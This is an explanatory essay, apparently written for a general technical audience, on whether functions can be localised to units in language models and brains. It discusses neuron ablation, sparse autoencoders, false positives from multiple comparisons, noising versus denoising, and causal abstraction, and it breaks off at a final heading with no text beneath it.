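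To check whether the agreement units respond to any odd sentence, Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs to change the meaning but not the grammar. The units they found this way overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the lowest overlap between types of agreement. They did not test whether ablating the units shared between types of agreement damages every type and spares other grammar. The overlap between types suggests a common mechanism, but it is evidence of which units respond and doesn't show that agreement depends on them.

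### Choosing units by their estimated effect

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) obtained much clearer results for reasoning. They selected MLP neurons by attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output score. For each of 46 tasks, the prompts were pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". A contrast localiser uses only the difference in activation. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 4 and its gradient is 0.01, while another's differs by 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The first neuron has the larger difference in activation, but the second has the larger estimated effect on the output score (0.5 against 0.04).

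The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. They then ablated the neurons for one task, mainly by replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

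| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

The earlier studies lacked or failed this test of specificity, but all four domains passed it. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. The effect was smallest for social reasoning, where disabling the neurons for one task lowered scores on the other social tasks by only 7.9 points. Many of the neurons that matter for one social task may therefore not matter for another.

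Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might represent topics such as emotions or materials instead of kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues use GPT-2 as a check because it represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers also found that similarity of meaning between prompts did not fully account for the overlap. These checks make a purely topical explanation less likely, but GPT-2 is a much weaker model overall and may also represent topics less distinctly.

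The comparison with the human brain is less secure than the ablation results. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to the brain network that each task was expected to engage, but they note that many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner.

An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, compared the circuits (sets of connected components) for formal tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, with those for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Han and colleagues report that it found some separation between the two. The study treated all functional tasks as one category, so it could not show whether different kinds of reasoning use different parts of a model.

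### Why some localisers worked

The term "language units" covers two quite different sets of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues' contrast between sentences and nonwords picks out units involved in almost anything a model does with meaningful text. Damage to them is easy to detect on any test, but its effects are not specific to language. Most of Han and colleagues' language tasks involve choices such as "man" or "men", which a model can get wrong and still solve a reasoning problem. After they ablated the neurons identified with these tasks, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason.

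For narrower functions, the successful studies had either hundreds of examples or pairs matched in nearly everything except the function of interest. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had both, and tested the units on new examples of the same phenomenon. The arithmetic localiser, by contrast, used simple sums to find units, which were then tested on algebra, geometry and probability. A poor result on those tests could mean that the units do not matter, or that they matter only for addition and subtraction.

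Selecting units by their effect on the answer probably helped too, since activation differences poorly predicted which units the mathematics and theory-of-mind tests depended on. But Han and colleagues also used different units, tasks and models, so their success cannot be credited to the selection method alone. Model size probably does not explain the difference, because Jamaa and colleagues' contrasts failed in a group that included models with 70 to 90 billion parameters. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same neurons in the same models, with the same pairs of problems, and compare the damage from ablating the neurons each method selects to isolate the effect of the selection method.

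## Whether single neurons and features settle the question

Testing every unit separately avoids averaging, but other obstacles to localisation remain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested units separately in a machine that engineers already understood completely. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The simulation gives the exact state of each of the processor's 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) at every moment.

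### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system still drew each game's first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. Someone using the logic of a lesion study could conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that aren't specific to any game.

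A general-purpose part can look specialised. Suppose that a faulty transistor makes the chip's adder go wrong only when both numbers have a 1 in the fourth binary place. It then gets 8 + 9 wrong (1000 + 1001) but 8 + 3 right (1000 + 0011). If the opening instructions of Donkey Kong include a sum like the first and those of the other games do not, only Donkey Kong fails. If a programmer added such a sum to Space Invaders, both games would depend on that transistor, even though the chip had not changed.

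The experiment covers only the start of three games, so it gives weak evidence of specificity. It also doesn't quite establish that a game depends on a particular transistor. A transistor that normally stays off throughout a game may contribute nothing to it, yet forcing that transistor on may still stop the game. Ablation in a language model has the same weakness when it sets a unit to a value the unit rarely takes.

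Recording from single transistors was no more helpful. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each one switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few were clearly tuned to particular brightnesses, as neuroscientists report for visual neurons. But they knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they show are not directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the apparent tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

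*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design computers in separate layers, so the people who lay out transistors need not know anything about the games a chip will run. Brains and artificial networks change gradually, and learning adjusts their parts according to how well the whole system performs. This may tie single units more closely to things in the outside world, as with the cells in the face patches. The objection is a good reason to expect more meaningful units in a trained network than in a processor, but it does not make a lesion test with three tasks any better at identifying what a unit does.

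### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

For several years, many interpretability researchers thought the neurons of trained networks were hard to label too. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units.

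Two units are enough to represent three concepts in this way. Give each concept a direction, with the directions 120° apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only concept 1 is present, the two units take the values in $d_1$. A later layer can check for each concept by taking the dot product of the activity with that concept's direction. The result is 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold at zero gives the right answer. If any two concepts are present, the result is 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the third, and the threshold still works. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every result is zero.

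Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. Larger layers have far more room for concepts, because two random directions in a layer of 1,600 units typically overlap by only about 0.025. In the example, unit 1 has the same value, −0.5, for concepts 2 and 3, so they cannot be distinguished even from a perfect recording of that unit, with no averaging.

If networks work like this, the natural parts to study are directions instead of neurons. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to reconstruct a layer's activations $x$ from a small number of active features:

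$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + c$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used 64 times as many features as the layer has units, with $k = 32$. For a layer of 4,096 units, that means 262,144 features, of which 32 describe any one token. Anthropic extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

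A feature's value, like a voxel's, starts out as a weighted sum over many units. Training sets the feature's weights, whereas anatomy and blood vessels set the voxel's. There are also more features than units, so together the features can preserve most of what the layer contains. Switching from neurons to features therefore changes how researchers group units, but leaves open whether the network uses those groups.

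### The case for neurons in 2026

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence, including a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require a later part of the network to read the combination back out, but the essay reports that none does. It attributes the messy last layer of the same image classifier to the network's architecture. Improving the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

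For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In the 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, which Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

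How many jobs a neuron seems to have depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow by adding related cases, and describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last cases might call them unrelated. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have extra jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat". The analysis had missed this because it looked only at earlier words. The count also depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. The 90% is only a rough indication, which is how Cammarata presents it.

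In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with more systematic tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron studied. Using the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

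The 73% result is more informative because it concerns what the neuron contributes to the model's predictions. Telling a neuron's preferred passages from random ones is easier, and a description could succeed at that while missing what the neuron does.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), tested the first result on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert untouched because it processes every token. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, up from 7.8%. The reply weakens the claim that few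 neurons matter at a time, which is separate from the claim that each has one job. It does not test the 90% figure.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron does to the model's output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector $w$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a$:

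$$\text{contribution} = a\,w$$

Shone and Dunlap interpret $w$ by the tokens it promotes and check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not directly confirm Cammarata's figure, which is a share of neuron poles rather than of cases.

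In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when described by its inputs, but it has one simple function when described by its output. An experimenter who ablated it and tested only questions about the Bible might call it a Gospel neuron, repeating the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor.

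A neuron can also be readable without being where the model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

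Other work supports using neurons to find small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

These findings concern MLP neurons, so they don't justify conclusions about every unit in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLPs, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues, which are single entries in the residual stream, could each mix many concepts even if the model's MLP neurons do not.

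### False results at fine resolution

A test of single units can also find an effect where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the photographs.

The cause was a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. If a scan has 150,000 voxels with no real response, and a researcher tests each one at a threshold of $p < 0.001$, about 150 will pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each voxel would then need a p-value below

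$$\frac{0.05}{150{,}000} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

Averaging does not cause this fault, and smaller voxels would make it worse. Halving the length of each voxel's sides would give eight times as many voxels to test, and about 1,200 false positives at the uncorrected threshold. Testing all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL without correction would also produce many false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result with Google's language model BERT, with all its weights randomised. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they looked for directions of variation that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several passed an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, but they would probably not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

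A probe trained on the same random network also did better than guessing, and a correction would not help here. Random layers still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The activations do carry information about sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to compute it.

A better comparison is therefore with the same architecture and random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained model and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$th of $B$ random models, then

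$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of the trained BERT model, but they did not reliably do better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the word representations that enter the network.

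A third test gave a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the final layers. So training added spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

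Sparse autoencoders can give misleading results for a related reason. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then tested whether the descriptions helped it identify the tokens that activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared scored close to chance.

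Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description such as "fires on the word *river*" can be accurate and score highly in a random network, but it identifies nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. The gap they found between random and trained networks was larger in small models, and they tested only the Pythia family.

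### Four faults, and what finer resolution does to them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides such failures into four kinds, which let us say more precisely when it helps to look at smaller parts.

| Fault | Example | Effect of finer resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result comes from noise or a missing correction | The salmon's "active" voxels | Often worse, because there are more tests |
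| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | One label for an attention head whose dimensions have opposite effects | Helps if the smaller parts have simpler roles; harms if the function lies in their combination |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Shared or separate cells for pain and rejection | Helps if pooling caused the ambiguity, but not if redundancy did |
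| Mismatch: the measurement is not about what the claim is about | The Donkey Kong transistor | None |

Interpretability research has misidentified what even very small parts of a network do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which single neurons in BERT seemed to encode a concept but did not. The concept a neuron seemed to encode could change when the researchers used a different set of texts.

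It also cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that patching a single direction can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose that unit $u$ is 0 for one prompt and 2 for another, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Unit $v$ controls the answer, but is 0 for both prompts. If an experimenter copies only the activity along the diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from the second run into the first, the units change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The answer changes because $v$ is now 1, a value it does not take in either ordinary run. The intervention shows that the direction can control the answer, but does not show that the model uses it to distinguish the prompts.

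Redundancy is harder to deal with, because an experimenter can know the state of every unit and still not be able to choose between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two units, $A$ and $B$, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Experiment | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
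| No intervention | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

If units A and B can each produce a behaviour without the other, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher might wrongly dismiss both. A common test of a proposed circuit keeps its units and ablates the rest. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B, since they are equally small.

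The last two rows resolve the ambiguity. If B alone produced the output, setting A to 1 would have no effect when the input is 0, but it changes the output to 1. The same argument rules out A alone. The experimenter could already observe every unit but needed a different intervention. In this network the right intervention is easy to find, but in a large one the backup pathways may depend on the prompt, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

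## When a claim about a group of units can be checked

Researchers who study brains or neural networks pool units in three ways. An fMRI scanner averages activity within each voxel into one number. Experimenters who patch a window of layers or edit a set of heads intervene on many units at once and record a single effect. Both fields also average results over people or prompts. Most published maps combine two of these methods. A group brain map averages activity within voxels and then across participants, and the causal-tracing map of GPT-2 XL averages the effect of restoring ten layers at a time over 1,000 facts.

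| What researchers pool | Example | What the pooled number hides | Finer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The value of a voxel | Which units changed, and in which direction | Record single units |
| Interventions | Restoring ten layers together | Which layers mattered, and whether they needed or could replace one another | Intervene on single layers and smaller groups |
| Results | An average over prompts or people | Opposite effects in different cases | Score each prompt or person separately |

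Averaging activity across neurons in a brain scan causes the most lasting loss of information, because the scanner never records the neurons separately. After a pooled experiment on a network, the activations of individual units and the scores for each prompt remain available, so other researchers can check them.

### Two units joined by AND or OR

A group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects. Suppose units A and B are both 1 in a clean run and both 0 in a corrupted run, and together they determine an output that is also 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both units are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is.

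An experimenter can test the units by copying their corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) or their clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising, as in causal tracing). The table shows how much the output changes.

| Gate | Experiment | A alone | B alone | Sum | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AND | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
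| OR | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The joint effect is 1 in every row, while the sum of the separate effects is 0 or 2. The joint effect would equal that sum in both experiments only if the output added the contributions of A and B.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), both AND and OR arrangements can occur in real language models. An attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like part of an AND gate, and redundant backup heads behave like an OR gate.

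In GPT-2 XL, restoring a window of MLP layers together recovered more than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, as happens when denoising an AND gate. The truthfulness edits look more like an OR gate, since changing any one of several heads was enough.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the difference between the two experiments to sort the connections in language models. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. A greedy search, for example, removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. If connections A and B feed an OR gate, where either one is enough, the search removes A without loss and then keeps B, because B has become essential. It would have kept A instead if it had tested B first. Methods that estimate each effect from a gradient miss both connections.

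Chen and colleagues therefore ran both experiments. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both is additive. They found that OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needed. The two experiments must use equally strict thresholds, or some additive connections will look like AND or OR. The same asymmetry between noising and denoising appears in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026).

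### A component that helps on half the prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a large effect completely. Imagine a component that pushes a model towards answering "yes". On questions whose correct answer is "yes", it raises the probability of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, and on the others it lowers that probability by 20. If the test has equal numbers of each, the mean effect is

$$\tfrac12(20) + \tfrac12(-20) = 0$$

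A component that did nothing would get the same score. The root mean square of the effects distinguishes the two components, because it is 20 points for the first and zero for the second.

The mean also depends on the mix of questions in the test. If the answer to 70% of them were "yes", the same component would seem to improve accuracy by 8 points. Someone might then call it a reasoning component, although it only makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

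Checking for such cancellation is easier in a network than in a brain. Running a model twice on the same prompt with the same settings gives essentially the same effect, so any spread across prompts reflects real differences between them. A person's brain response varies from one scan to the next, so researchers have to scan the same people repeatedly to tell whether two participants really differ or the scanner was noisy.

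### Total cholesterol as a cause

A group of units can be treated as a single cause if all the combinations of unit values that produce a given overall value have the same effect on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this condition in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with total cholesterol, which combines HDL and LDL. In their hypothetical example, HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it. HDL also causes another illness, which they call Disease 1.

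| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease | The same risk in their second example | Risk of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% | 90% |

In the first example, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" might produce a 10% or 80% risk of heart disease, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. At the frequencies they assume for high HDL and LDL, 48% of the population has heart disease, so the treatment could help or harm. Observing people who already have medium cholesterol would not resolve the ambiguity, because 61% of them would have heart disease, a rate that matches neither treatment.

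A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. A trial of a drug that raised HDL would give a risk of 10%, but its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would produce a risk of 80%.

In the second example, both ways of reaching "medium" give a 30% risk of heart disease, so total cholesterol is a legitimate cause of heart disease. It is still not a legitimate cause of Disease 1, whose risk is either 90% or 20% depending on how "medium" is reached. Whether a variable is sound or ambiguous therefore depends on the outcome. Similarly, a brain region's average activity might be a good variable for predicting whether someone sees a face but a bad one for predicting whose face it is.

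The two figures of 30% have to match exactly, which would be a coincidence in nature. Causal inference usually assumes that such coincidences don't occur, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax one of its usual assumptions to allow for this case. Most coarse variables that researchers use are probably only approximately legitimate.

Under this condition, the average of A and B is a legitimate variable for both the AND and OR gates, even though the scores for single units were misleading. If the average is 0.5, the AND gate outputs 0 and the OR gate outputs 1, whichever unit is on. But if the output requires A to be on and B to be off, an average of 0.5 is compatible with either output.

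The result of removing a component may depend on what the experimenter puts in its place. The choice of replacement made little difference for Han and colleagues' reasoning neurons, which makes their claim more secure, but the causal-tracing peak nearly vanished under a different kind of corruption.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction turns this condition into a test. It compares a detailed model $\mathcal L$, such as a network with all its neurons, with a simpler model $\mathcal H$ that has fewer variables. A function $\tau$ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, and a function $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The simpler model is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention $i$ under consideration,

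$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where "Solve" means the state that the model reaches after the intervention. In words, intervening on the neurons and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention on the summary.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, developed an earlier version of this definition, which also allows for chance. They also proved a theorem about a set of upstream units that affects a set of downstream units, where all the effects are linear. The upstream average is a valid cause of the downstream average if every upstream unit has the same total effect.

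If two upstream units each add 3 times their activity to a downstream total, setting them to (4, 0) or (0, 4) gives the same average, 2, and the same total, 12. If the second unit instead has no net effect downstream, the totals are 12 and 0 although the average is still 2, so the average is no longer a valid cause.

Rubenstein and colleagues mention that researchers might treat the motor cortex as a single entity responsible for movement. Real cortex can't meet the condition of their theorem exactly, because excitatory and inhibitory cells have opposite effects on their targets. The average might still work well if the two kinds of cell always changed together in fixed proportions. Whether an abstraction holds depends on which interventions are allowed, and Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would fail if they allowed more interventions.

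*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to artificial networks. In one example, a small network takes two pairs of shapes as input and has to output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this task determines whether the first pair matches, determines whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether the two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues propose that four neurons in the network's first hidden layer encode whether the first pair matches, and that four others encode whether the second pair does.

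The proposal makes a prediction that could be false. Suppose the network receives two triangles, then a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct answer is "false". An experimenter then runs the network on another input, whose first pair is a square and a triangle, and copies the activations of the first group of four neurons from that run into the original one. If those neurons encode whether the first pair matches, the network should treat both pairs as mismatched and answer "true", although its input has not changed.

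With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so an experimenter can do this swap in 6,561 ways for either group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the network follows the algorithm, and used code to confirm that every swap gave the predicted result. When a network follows an algorithm only roughly, they measure how closely it does so by the share of swaps that give the predicted result, called interchange intervention accuracy.

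The four neurons can take different values for a square with a triangle than for a square with a pentagon. Calling both states "mismatched" ignores that difference, and the test checks whether ignoring it is harmless. A tracing score for a layer doesn't include this check, because it measures how much the layer's activations matter without relying on any interpretation of them. Researchers can treat the full output of a layer as one variable, since fixing it fixes every number it contains. But if they replace those numbers with a label such as "the fact about Seattle", they risk ignoring differences that matter.

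### Rerunning the experiment on smaller parts

Comparing voxels with groups of artificial units must draw on several literatures. Spirtes and Scheines wrote about diets, Rubenstein and colleagues about systems of equations, and Chen and colleagues about language models. None of them measured how often researchers claim too much in neuroscience or in the study of neural networks, so their work can support conclusions about which errors are possible and how easily others can detect them, but not about which field makes more of them.

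Network researchers have a large advantage in detection. Geiger and colleagues point out that people can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible.

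Such claims have been checked sooner in neural networks than in brains. Kanwisher and colleagues described the face area in 1997, Tsao and colleagues published recordings from a macaque face patch nine years later, and the human single-cell studies came later still. The argument about pain and rejection still rests mainly on voxels. But within a year of the original causal-tracing study, other researchers had restored its layers one at a time and tested whether tracing predicts where edits work. The claim about truthfulness and attention heads stood for about two years before Wang and Veitch tested random heads. Outsiders cannot run such checks on a model whose weights a company keeps private, but the best-known claims concern open models.

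Disproving a localisation claim can also be cheap. If someone claims that 16 particular heads are special, a few random sets of 16 that work equally well are enough to refute it. If none of the random sets works, the claim gains support at a known rate. When $k$ random sets all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of sets that would succeed is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

This is about 12% for 24 sets and 1% for 300. Testing a sample of sets is enough to show that successful ones are rare, although 1% of all possible sets of 16 heads would still be an enormous number.

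### Too many subsets and too many answers

Confirming that a group is the only one responsible is much harder, because a system with $n$ components has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. A window of ten layers has 1,023, which a researcher can test. The 48 heads that Li and colleagues edited to make a model more truthful have about 280 trillion, which would take almost 9,000 years to test at a thousand per second. Testing pairs is feasible even for all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, which form only 523,776 pairs, but a function with three backups would still work after any pair was removed.

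In *Trading places*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman uses this problem to criticise both fields. He notes that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that settling for an approximate understanding does not remove the difficulty. Interventions can also wrongly link part of a network to a function, and edits outside the supposedly responsible part can change the same behaviour. Gershman concludes that these results should worry neuroscientists too, because they use stimulation and silencing to localise functions in much the same way.

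Critics normally cite brain imaging as a reason to distrust claims about networks. Gershman instead cites networks as a reason to distrust claims about brains, including those based on interventions as well as scans. He is right that an intervention alone doesn't establish a function's location. But the exponential result concerns the worst case for a complete account of a circuit. A particular claim, such as that certain heads matter more than others, needs far fewer tests.

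Exhaustive testing may still leave several answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search completely. One computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so there were only 64 subsets of hidden neurons. The researchers looked for circuits that could compute the function alone, and for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps. They found many perfect circuits, and several valid readings of each.

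They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under the kind of interventions that Geiger and colleagues use. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place. Incompatible explanations of the same network therefore passed the field's own test, even though there was no averaging, no noise and no untested subsets.

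How much it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or lets them control it, and then having several does no harm. But the claim "this is the part responsible for X" implies that there is only one such part. Their networks were tiny and computed simple logical functions, so the results don't show how many competing explanations a large language model would allow. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, which should at least reduce the number.

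### Questions that belong at a coarse scale

Some researchers argue that finer-grained analysis is not always better. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons. It notes that meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

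*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes the more moderate case that researchers should state which level of analysis each study's claim concerns. It adopts three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrates them with a cash register. At one level, the register performs addition. At another, it follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying the remainder. At the lowest, it is a set of gears or electronic circuits. Examining a gear more closely would not reveal whether the machine adds correctly, just as studying one bird would not reveal the rule that each bird in a flock steers towards the average heading of its neighbours.

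The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the related criticism that feature analysis describes features in isolation, although many behaviours arise from several components interacting across layers. A complete list of what each neuron responds to would omit those interactions.

These are good reasons to ask coarse questions, but they don't guarantee that a particular coarse variable is a good one. Temperature is a good one because, for many purposes, it doesn't matter which molecules are moving fast, and physicists can explain why. Rubenstein and colleagues note that researchers often use aggregate measurements with little theory to justify them. Experiments have to show that a layer, a voxel or a direction across thousands of neurons is a good variable too. Models still work after losing whole layers, but this is weak evidence for any coarse description, since redundancy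 would have the same effect.

### What "MRI for AI" means

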